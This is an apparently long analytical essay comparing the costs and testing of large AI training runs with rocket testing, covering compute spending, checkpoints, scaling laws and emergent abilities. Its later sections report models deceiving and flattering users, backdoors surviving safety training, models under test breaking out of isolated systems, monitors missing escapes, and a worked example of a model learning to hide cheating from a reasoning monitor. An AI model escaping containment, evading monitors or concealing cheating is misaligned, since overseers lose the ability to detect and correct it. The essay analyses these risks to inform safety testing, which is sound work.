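Final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies, but the exact shares are uncertain. OpenAI's $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. The company was spreading the research cost over several years, and one year's share was $1 billion. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. If the company had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs 8% of it. These figures also come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, but the total spending used for that figure still includes the research behind those models, which Denain and Wu could not remove.

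The shares measure spending, and chips do less arithmetic per dollar in experiments than in a final run, because jobs crash and chips sit idle while engineers look for bugs. The final runs would therefore make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

Anthropic has since published larger figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use of its Claude models. OpenAI's $5 billion covered a whole year. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the $5.93 billion. If its final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of it, as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months, shared among several models.

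### What survives a failed run

A failed training run leaves the chips, the network between them and the building intact, whereas SpaceX loses the vehicle when Starship breaks up. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that hardware, with its purchase price spread over its working life, made up roughly half to two thirds of the cost of developing several large models. Staff accounted for most of the rest, and energy for only 2% to 6%.

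Most of the money pays for the use of machines. If GPT-4.5 trained on 63,000 chips, the middle of Epoch AI's range, and each cost $40,000 to buy and install, the cluster would have cost about $2.5 billion, more than six times the run's estimated price of $390 million. If the hardware lasts four years, the four-month run would have used up a twelfth of its value, or about $210 million. The other $180 million would have paid for electricity, the building, and the cloud company's other costs and profit.

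As with the engine stand at Stennis, most of the money goes to keeping the equipment available, and an AI developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them. Most of Anthropic's contracts require a minimum payment, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic records the expense as the capacity becomes available. One more run on chips it has already rented therefore adds very little to its bills.

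But those chips have other uses, and Anthropic could earn money with them. The company told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its available computing. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers, or about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If a $500 million run took chips away from those customers, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion in revenue at that average. That is an upper estimate, because the company would presumably turn away its least profitable work first and would save the fees it pays to partners.

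Renting replacement chips at short notice caps the loss, although Anthropic says such capacity usually costs more per unit. Anthropic bought $5 billion of this short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A manager should therefore price a run at the cost of renting replacements for the chips it uses. If those cost twice the usual rate, a $500 million run costs $1 billion.

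The best-known price in this market is the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which operates large AI data centres as well as rockets. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's May registration statement. The fee applies through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the three years.

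It is out of date, however, because the two companies later amended the deal. According to Anthropic's October filing, the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither company can now give notice before January 2027 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

The fee also doesn't buy two and a half $500 million training runs a month. *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026) reports that Tom Brown, who is in charge of Anthropic's computing, wrote in May that the company would use the SpaceX capacity for inference, which means running finished models for users. The capacity may still help training indirectly. Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource shared across all its work, so serving customers from SpaceX's data centres can free other chips for research.

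### Two large tests or twenty small ones

Suppose a developer would lose $2 billion in repairs, repeated training and delayed sales if it found a new model's faults only at the end of the final run. If each test is a full run at $500 million, the square-root rule, which balances the cost of testing against the cost of late discovery, gives √(2,000/500) = 2 tests. If each test is a small run at $5 million, the rule gives √(2,000/5) = 20 tests.

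The developer was going to release one of the two full runs anyway, so the rule recommends a single full-size rehearsal. The rehearsal costs $500 million and halves the cost of late redesign from $2 billion to $1 billion, for a total of $1.5 billion. Twenty small runs cost $100 million and leave $100 million of late redesign, for a total of $200 million.

The comparison is that lopsided only because the rule assumes that every test exposes every fault present. For that to hold in AI training, a small run with a hundredth of the computing must go wrong in the same ways as the full one. If training becomes unstable at full size, it must also become unstable in the small run. Whichever of two recipes is better in the small run must also be better in the large one. Any bad behaviour in the finished large model must also appear in the small one, and a repair that works on the small model must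 also work on the large one.

Small combustion chambers did not meet that standard for rocket engines. Scaling laws, the formulas that predict a large model's performance from smaller ones, provide part of what a developer needs.

If the small runs reveal only some of the faults, measured by what they would cost to fix late, the rest stay hidden until the final run:

| Share of the avoidable cost that small runs can reveal | Best number of small runs | Total cost, without a rehearsal ($ million) |
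|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 200 |
| 80% | 18 | 579 |
| 50% | 14 | 1,141 |
| 30% | 11 | 1,510 |
| 10% | 6 | 1,863 |

The full-size rehearsal, at $1.5 billion, beats the small runs only if they reveal less than about 31%. If a developer does the small runs first and then the rehearsal, the rehearsal still costs $500 million and saves half of whatever they left, so it pays for itself if they missed more than half of the avoidable cost. These figures favor the rehearsal because they assume it finds every fault, and a full run can miss some.

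So the developer needs to know only whether small runs reveal more than half of what matters, not the precise figure. The answer probably differs between kinds of fault. Small runs may reveal most of the bugs in the training program but very little about abilities that appear only in the larger model.

The rule doesn't explain most of what developers spend before a final run. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on computing in 2024 besides its final runs. If all of it had gone on $5 million tests, and OpenAI had used the rule to choose how many to run, the avoidable cost would have been ($4.5 billion)² / $5 million, or about $4 trillion, which is more than any late redesign costs.

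Most of the money must have gone on finding a better design, which is closer to Loch and colleagues' search among candidates than to testing. An experiment that shows a new training method doesn't work rules out a candidate, but it doesn't find a fault in the model the company is about to build. The tenfold gap therefore doesn't prove that AI developers test thoroughly, because it includes the money they spent on inventing new methods.

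### How long runs take and how often models appear

At $2 per chip-hour, a $500 million run uses 250 million chip-hours, or 104 days on 100,000 chips. That is within Epoch AI's range of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably trained that model from May to September 2024 and released it in February 2025, about five months after training ended.

A $5 million run needs 2.5 million chip-hours, or a little over ten days on 10,000 chips. Twenty such runs, one after another, would take about seven months. Two batches of ten would take three weeks on 100,000 chips, the same number the full run uses, and the engineers could plan the second batch using what they learned from the first. Developers who rent large clusters can therefore save time by running tests in parallel, but they must take the chips from other work.

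The interval between releases depends on which models one counts. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-4.5 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the gaps were 23, five and 13 months. The 23-month and 13-month gaps are much longer than the average of 93 days between Starship flights.

But OpenAI released many other models in between. Epoch AI lists about a dozen for the year to March 2025 and presumes that OpenAI made most of them by further training GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini. Anthropic also updates its models quickly, and released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, about two months after Opus 5. AI developers look faster than SpaceX if we count every update, but several times slower if we count only new large pretraining runs. The count of pretraining runs is the right one for measuring how often developers test a new design at full size.

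Anthropic spent nearly $1 billion a month on training, research and its own use of Claude in early 2026. With $2 billion avoidable, a full-size rehearsal is worth running only if it costs less than $1 billion in total. The run itself would cost $500 million, which leaves enough for about two weeks of delay if the whole programme has to wait. The rehearsal would take more than three months, so it is worth running only if nearly everyone has useful work to do in the meantime.

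The developer can shorten the wait by stopping early. A rocket that fails after four minutes has used up a whole vehicle, while a run that goes wrong ten days into a hundred has used a tenth of its chip time, or about $50 million. Engineers watch the model's prediction error and can test checkpoints throughout the run. A full-size run is therefore a fairly cheap way to find faults that appear early, but an expensive way to find those that appear only after the last stage of training.

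### Checkpoints and copies

A model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a disk costing at most a few hundred dollars. The checkpoint needed to resume training is several times larger because it includes the running averages used to adjust the weights, but storing it still costs a trivial amount compared with the run. If training fails, engineers can go back to a checkpoint saved before the failure, whereas a rocket company can't restore a vehicle that has exploded.

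Saving does interrupt the run a little, so engineers have to choose how often to do it. If saving takes *s* minutes, the machines fail on average every *M* minutes and the engineers save every *T* minutes, the share of time lost is about

*s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

The first part is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost to failures, which averages half an interval per failure. As with the number of tests, the sum is smallest when the two parts are equal. That gives *T* = √(2*sM*), which the computer scientist John Young published in 1974.

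Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 chips, during which unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. If saving took one minute, the best interval between saves would be about 19 minutes, and the run would lose about 10% of its time, not counting restarts. If saving took ten seconds, the best interval would be eight minutes and the loss 4%. Meta reported that the run was working more than 90% of the time and needed major intervention from engineers only three times.

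Recovery was harder in an earlier Meta run. In 2022 the company published an account of training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and engineers replaced over 100 machines. During a manual restart they stopped the run, tested the machines for faults, removed the bad ones and continued from the last checkpoint. They lost only the work since that checkpoint and the hours spent on diagnosis.

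At times the prediction error also rose sharply instead of falling, a problem that new machines would not have fixed. The engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint in which certain internal numbers were still healthy, then resumed with smaller adjustments to the weights. They also tried changing the method of adjusting the weights partway through the run, saw progress stall, and changed back, whereas a similar experiment on a rocket would have used up a vehicle.

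The recovery worked because the problem was visible soon after it began, so an earlier checkpoint was free of it. Monitoring therefore matters as much as saving checkpoints. If the fault is in the training data from the first day, every checkpoint contains it. If it enters in the third week and nobody notices until the tenth, going back means losing seven weeks of training.

Developers can also train several models from one checkpoint. Epoch AI assumes that each of OpenAI's o-series models, which were trained to reason at length, took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the model it started from. If the starting model cost $50 million to train, each branch would cost between $0.5 million and $15 million. A developer can therefore try several versions of the later training stages without paying for pretraining again, much as a rocket company could test different upper stages on one reusable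 booster, except that a checkpoint doesn't wear out.

This also helps engineers find causes. They can train twice from the same checkpoint, changing one thing the second time, and compare the results. A rocket team can't make as exact a comparison, because no two vehicles are quite identical.

Copies are much less useful as evidence of reliability. A rocket's long run of successful flights is convincing partly because it covers many boosters and many days. A developer can make 300 copies of a model in minutes, but they are all identical. Giving them 300 varied tasks shows how often that model fails on tasks of that kind, but not how often it fails on other kinds of task or how often a second model trained from the same recipe would fail.

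A bad weld affects one booster, which the company can ground, but a fault in a model's weights reaches every customer at once, and millions of people may encounter it on the same day. If the developer has a fix and still controls the copies, it can also deliver the fix to everyone at once. It cannot recall weights it has published for download.

### Falling costs and new designs

Training has something like a learning curve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The arithmetic that chips provide per dollar has also doubled roughly every two and a half years. Together, these trends would cut the cost of matching a $500 million model's performance to about $36 million after two years, or to between $10 million and about $90 million across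 Ho and colleagues' range.

This fall differs from Wright's rule for aircraft in two ways. It depends more on research and the passage of time than on how many models a company has trained. A company that has built nothing can also benefit from it, by reading other people's papers or by training on the output of a better model. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic said MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for such training. They expected these followers to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their spending on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

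Computing prices can also rise when demand is high. Anthropic's purchase of $5 billion of short-term capacity in one quarter shows the risk of basing a budget on the long-run trend alone.

Developers have so far spent the savings on more research. OpenAI's computing budget for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion or so in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. A manager should therefore expect the next model to stay expensive even as last year's becomes cheap.

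AI developers also commit to computing capacity before they know which models they will train on it. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Rijo puts its commitments at $895.4 billion. Chips that can train almost any model are more like a rocket factory's general-purpose buildings and cranes than its moulds, so changing a model's design wastes little. The larger risk is that revenue arrives late while Anthropic still has to pay for the capacity, because it cannot easily leave most of the contracts.

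The machinery becomes more reliable with experience. Meta's OPT-175B run had about one interruption for every 14,000 hours of chip time, and its Llama 3 run had one for every 51,000. Meta may not have counted interruptions in exactly the same way for both runs, and the chips were different, but a nearly fourfold improvement in about two and a half years looks like the reliability growth that Duane found in aircraft accessories.

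The models themselves have no such steady curve. A new generation usually brings new data, a new size and new training methods, so it resembles a new version of Starship more than another vehicle of the same version. The tests, the tools and the staff's experience carry over, but a long record of good behaviour applies only to the old weights.

Even an update to one model can undo an earlier repair, because further training can change every weight, whereas replacing a seal in an engine leaves the nozzle unchanged. A developer who fixes one fault through further training has to rerun the old tests to confirm that the others are still fixed.

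## Predicting a large training run from smaller ones

Whether small runs can replace a full-size rehearsal depends on what the developer wants to predict. Researchers are best at predicting the loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token, or fragment of text. For each token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model with a loss of 3.0 gives the right token a typical probability of 5%, and one with a loss of 2.0 gives it about 14%.

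### Fitting a curve and extending it

As developers spend more computing on a run, the final loss usually falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law:

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *a* / *C*^*b*.

*C* is the number of operations in the run and *L* is the final loss. The floor, *c*, is the loss that would remain however large the run, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The constant *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* sets how fast the loss approaches the floor. Engineers train a series of small models by the same method, each with several times as many operations as the last. They find the *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit the measured losses, then use the fitted curve to predict the large run's loss.

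Suppose runs costing $50,000, $500,000 and $5 million end with losses of 3.00, 2.55 and 2.235. If the floor is 1.5, the losses are 1.50, 1.05 and 0.735 above it, so each tenfold increase in spending cuts the gap by 30%. A $500 million run is two more tenfold increases, so it should end 0.735 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.36 above the floor, at a loss of 1.86.

The engineers don't know the floor, though. Floors of 1.3 and 1.7 fit the same three runs almost as well, missing the middle one by less than 0.02, and they predict final losses of 1.81 and 1.92. On the original curve, a run costing about $185 million would reach a loss of 1.92, so an error of 0.06 in the loss is like a nearly threefold error in the budget. The engineers could add a $50 million run to the series, but the three curves differ by only 0.05 at that budget, so they would have to measure its loss precisely.

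### How the forecasts have done

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, the amount of training text and the computing used. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with a fixed amount of computing to train a very large model on relatively little text and stop well before the loss levelled off.

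That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. A run takes roughly 6 × weights × tokens operations, so a model with a quarter of the weights can be trained on four times as much text with the same computation. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model that beat the 280-billion-weight Gopher on a wide range of tasks using the same computation. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per weight. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, that means about 290 billion weights and 5.8 trillion tokens.

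*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the earlier mistake to the small runs. Kaplan and colleagues had worked out how best to divide compute between model size and training length from the early part of those runs, before their models had converged, and this favoured large models trained briefly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues, questioned the confidence intervals they reported.

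The best-known forecast came a year after Chinchilla. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code very accurately by fitting the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing. It made the prediction shortly after the run started, without using any results from it. At that ratio, the largest test for a $500 million run would cost only $50,000. Outsiders can't check the claim because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it used or the model's size.

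Marin trains language models in the open, so outsiders can check forecasts of its results. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a forecast for Marin's largest run, time-stamped on 25 August 2026, that used four smaller runs and the first 4% of the large one. Over the next 14 measurements, the forecast's average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law, which was fitted only to the smaller runs. The first few per cent of a large run therefore seem to be a useful test in themselves, and 4% of a $500 million run costs about $20 million.

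On 24 September, the run's public page marked it as crashed, when it was less than 15% complete. The researchers' forecast for the finished run, a loss of 2.03 with a range from 1.85 to 2.46, therefore remained untested. A loss of 2.46 would mean giving the right token a typical probability of 9%, and a loss of 1.85 would mean 16%.

### Carrying over settings and faults

Before a large run, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They can't afford to try dozens of values at full size, and the best value for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. A wider network adds up more numbers in each layer, so the same adjustment to every weight changes its output more.

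In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) rescaled the starting weights and the updates in each layer according to the network's width. An update then changes the network's internal signals by about the same amount at any width, and the best learning rate stays roughly constant. This lets settings tuned on a small network carry over to a larger one, much as matching the Reynolds number lets engineers apply measurements from a model aircraft to the full-size one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% as much compute as training the larger model once.

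Some faults can also be reproduced on a small scale. Teams had reported that large runs became unstable with settings that worked well in small ones. Wortsman and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, produced two of these instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate. In one, the scores that the network's attention layers use to weigh earlier words grow too large. Remedies that teams had used on large models worked equally well on the small ones. In two cases, Wortsman and colleagues could also predict an instability before it appeared by watching how certain internal quantities grew with scale.

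Rocket engineers would recognise this method of running a small version harder than normal until it fails as the large one does. But Wortsman and colleagues knew from large runs which failures to look for, and predicting failure without that knowledge is much harder. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models and several statistical methods the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best score was 0.66 for loss and 0.43 for reinforcement learning rewards. None of the models or statistical methods could reliably predict which runs would fail.

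### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, developers track how often the model succeeds at its tasks instead of its loss. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so a different curve fits them better. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*),

where *R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the computing that achieves half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on maths problems and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. When they continued to 100,000 chip-hours, the success rate levelled off near 0.65. The kind of power law used in pretraining, fitted to almost the same data, predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

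Khatri and colleagues predicted a run only twice as long as the part they fitted, whereas OpenAI extrapolated ten-thousandfold to predict GPT-4's loss. A developer who must pay for half a run to predict the other half saves much less. The forecasts are most useful for choosing between training recipes, because the recipe that leads early may have a lower ceiling. Suppose two recipes start at a success rate of 0.20, both with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there in 2,000 chip-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.65 and takes 6,000 chip-hours to get halfway.

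| Chip-hours | Success rate with the first recipe | Success rate with the second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 50,000 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

An engineer who compared the two recipes only at 2,000 chip-hours would choose the wrong one. If she fitted a curve to each, she could see that the second would overtake the first. But this works only if training stays stable, and the basic recipe that Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 chip-hours.

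Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) have since extended the range in simpler settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained agents to play two computer games and predicted the results of runs with up to a hundred times more computing. The average game score was a poor basis for prediction, so they used a chess-style rating based on how often each agent outscored the others in the same game. In both games the rating rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing. In one game, ten times as much computing added about 224 points, which on the usual chess scale means the stronger agent outscores the weaker one 78% of the time.

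Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In the same game, the best model size for a given budget sometimes shrank as the budget grew, which a single power law can't describe. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for similar caution with language models, since its simple laws closely match training only over a limited range of compute. More encouragingly, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that small models' pretraining loss predicts their performance after reinforcement learning.

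### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Customers care about what a model can do, and its loss is only a rough guide to that. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that two models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on real tasks. OpenAI did predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth as much compute. But it left out the 15 hardest problems and used only those that every model could solve at least once in many attempts, so the method can't predict when a model will first solve a problem that every small model fails.

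Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. By this definition nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the scorer accepts it only if all ten are right, and the model's chance of getting each token right is independent of the others:

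| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The chance of getting each token right rises smoothly, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. An engineer who measures the chance per token in small models could predict the jump. The jump still matters for safety, because a dangerous ten-step task also succeeds only if all ten steps work. The ability to do such a task therefore arrives suddenly, though the people responsible for safety may be able to predict it.

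Later research suggests that scoring explains some jumps but not all. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that some jumps remain under smoother scores. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, so no change of scoring would make the improvement gradual.

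Chance also affects whether and when a model learns an ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The models came in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size that differed in their random starting weights. Every model at the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller ones never did, and models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. In each model that learned, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped. When the researchers copied the attention patterns from just after the jump into the model just before it, they recovered most of the ability.

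A single small run can therefore mislead a developer. If 3 in 10 small models develop an ability, a developer who trains only one will miss it 70% of the time. With five models, the chance that none of them develops it falls to 17%. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found the same split between models that succeed and models that fail, and showed that this split can make progress look smooth or sudden depending on the random starting weights.

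If an internal change comes before an ability, developers may be able to use it as a warning. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for such a change in public checkpoints of three model families, for the simple skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The sign always came before the skill. In one family, the sign was present after 8 billion tokens and the skill after 12 billion, while in another, the sign was present after 1 billion and the skill after 21 billion. The lead varies too much to predict when the skill will appear, and the researchers already knew which skill and which sign to look for. Nobody has a list of signs for the abilities developers worry about most.

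Broad test scores are easier to predict than single abilities. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a law that predicts accuracy on several popular tests directly from the pretraining budget. But developers can greatly change a model's performance after pretraining, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance that models with a given budget are likely to reach, rather than a single expected score. Outsiders often don't know a model's training budget. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems he examined, including every one released in 2026.

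### Predicting how a model will behave

Developers also want to know whether a larger model will deceive people, flatter them or do more than its instructions allow. Researchers have no generally accepted formula for predicting this. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) states that "No comparable law exists for alignment", meaning for whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

The evidence on whether such problems grow with size is contradictory, even within one family of models. Canale cites a study of the Qwen2.5-VL models, which read both images and text. Between the 7-billion-weight and 72-billion-weight versions, the rate of answering from a question's wording without using the image fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, but the rate of agreeing with a user's false claim about an image rose from 72.4% to 95.3%. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that larger open models deceived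 somewhat less often, but size explained only about a third of the variation. Deception also increased from OpenAI's GPT-4o to the newer GPT-4.1. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that whether models' errors become more or less erratic with scale depended on the experiment.

Canale, an independent researcher, proposes measuring each problem separately, by how much work it takes to correct. In his formula, the effort grows as *N*^*α*, where *N* is the size of the model. If *α* is below 1, correction gets relatively cheaper as models grow, and if it is above 1, correction takes a growing share of the budget. He wrote down his methods before measuring the first exponents:

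| Problem | Measured *α* | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.9 times |
| Risky attitudes that the model states when asked | 0.48 | 3 times |
| Attacks on text classifiers | 0.60 | 4 times |
| Flattery (too uncertain to call) | 0.89 | 8 times |

These figures are encouraging, but they come from small open models and simple tests, and Canale makes no claim about today's largest models. He also tested a backdoor, a bad behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. Training removed it quickly when the trainer knew the trigger, but it survived general safety training at four of the five model sizes. Developers have to rely on general safety training for any fault they don't know about.

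Predictions from small models can also fail because the effort may be a sum of several power laws, in which the slowest-growing one can dominate at small sizes and the fastest-growing one at large sizes. Suppose the effort is *N*^0.5 + 0.01 × *N*^1.5. Between sizes 1 and 10, it grows with an apparent exponent of about 0.54. Extrapolating with that exponent to size 10,000 predicts an effort of about 140, but the true figure is 10,100.

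Developers can predict a model's behaviour better once the model exists. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers at OpenAI replayed past conversations through a finished but unreleased model and counted how often it misbehaved, to forecast the rate after release. The forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour. Where the rate changed by at least half, the method got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But where the rate barely changed, assuming that the new model would behave like the last one usually gave a better forecast. The researchers wrote in a post that models that use tools are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on files and networks that a replay can't easily reproduce.

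*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts which rare failures will appear when people send a model up to a thousand times more requests than the developer tested. It estimates how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of requests. Like OpenAI's method, this needs a finished model, so a developer gets no warning from either method before paying for the large run.

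This affects whether a full-size rehearsal is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a $500 million rehearsal paid for itself only if small runs missed more than about half of the $2 billion avoidable cost. Suppose small runs reveal 90% of the cost of training faults, 50% of the cost of surprises in ability and 10% of the cost of bad behaviour. If training faults make up half of the $2 billion and bad behaviour a fifth, small runs reveal 62% of it. The rehearsal would then save about $420 million, less than its price. If bad behaviour makes up half and training faults a fifth, small runs reveal only 38%, and the rehearsal saves about $650 million. The second result assumes that tests on the full-size model would reveal the bad behaviour.

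## Whether failures in AI testing teach what the next model needs

A full-scale test of a model is worthwhile only if the developer can survive any failure, notice it, work out why it happened, and expect the model to behave the same way with customers. Engineers check these four conditions before they risk a failed test of any machine. AI tests meet some of them more easily than others.

### What a model can damage during a test

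The damage a model can do depends mostly on which computers it can reach. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had entered the systems of outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes a string of cyber incidents at every major AI lab.

A developer can set something like a physical limit on the damage from a test by cutting the model off from the internet, so that it can harm only the machines around it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, and that it isolates whole clusters of computers.

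The limit holds only as long as the isolation does, but developers can test isolation to failure with little loss. If a model gets out of an inner compartment while an outer one holds, the engineers lose a few hours and learn which wall to repair. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out. In one such campaign, the models found weaknesses that the company then repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit. Isolation that contains today's strongest model may also fail to contain the next one.

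The walls and the monitors may not fail independently either. Suppose a model escapes its compartment in 2% of long runs and the monitors miss 5% of escapes. If these failures were independent, the chance of an undetected escape would be 0.1% per run. But a model clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding notice, and if the monitors miss half of its escapes, the chance is 1%. One reason to take this seriously is a flaw reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found it in a pilot review earlier that year, and it could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

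Monitoring also takes time. In August OpenAI was aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the run. The isolation therefore has to hold for up to an hour against a model that can act every few seconds.

### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

Engineers can see at once when a run's prediction error jumps, but bad behaviour is harder to notice. To detect it, OpenAI relies heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Its monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. If half of a $500 million run paid for generating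 the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring them would cost about $50 million.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki writes that the company can rely less and less on the chain of thought. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

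Fixing a failure in an AI model can also make later failures harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90% of the cheating. The developer then trains the model against whatever the monitor flags. Afterwards the model cheats on 5% of tasks, but it has learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning, so the monitor catches only 20% of it. Detected cheating has fallen from 9% of tasks to 1%, while undetected cheating has risen from 1% to 4%. Repairing a leaking tank doesn't normally make its pressure gauge less accurate, but AI training shapes both a model's behaviour and the evidence of it. For this reason, OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 would keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

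Checkpoints let engineers look for the cause of a fault by repeating a stage of training with one thing changed. This can show which stage produced the fault, but not always why. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says the results get harder to interpret as models become more capable. He also writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, and he doubts that researchers will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

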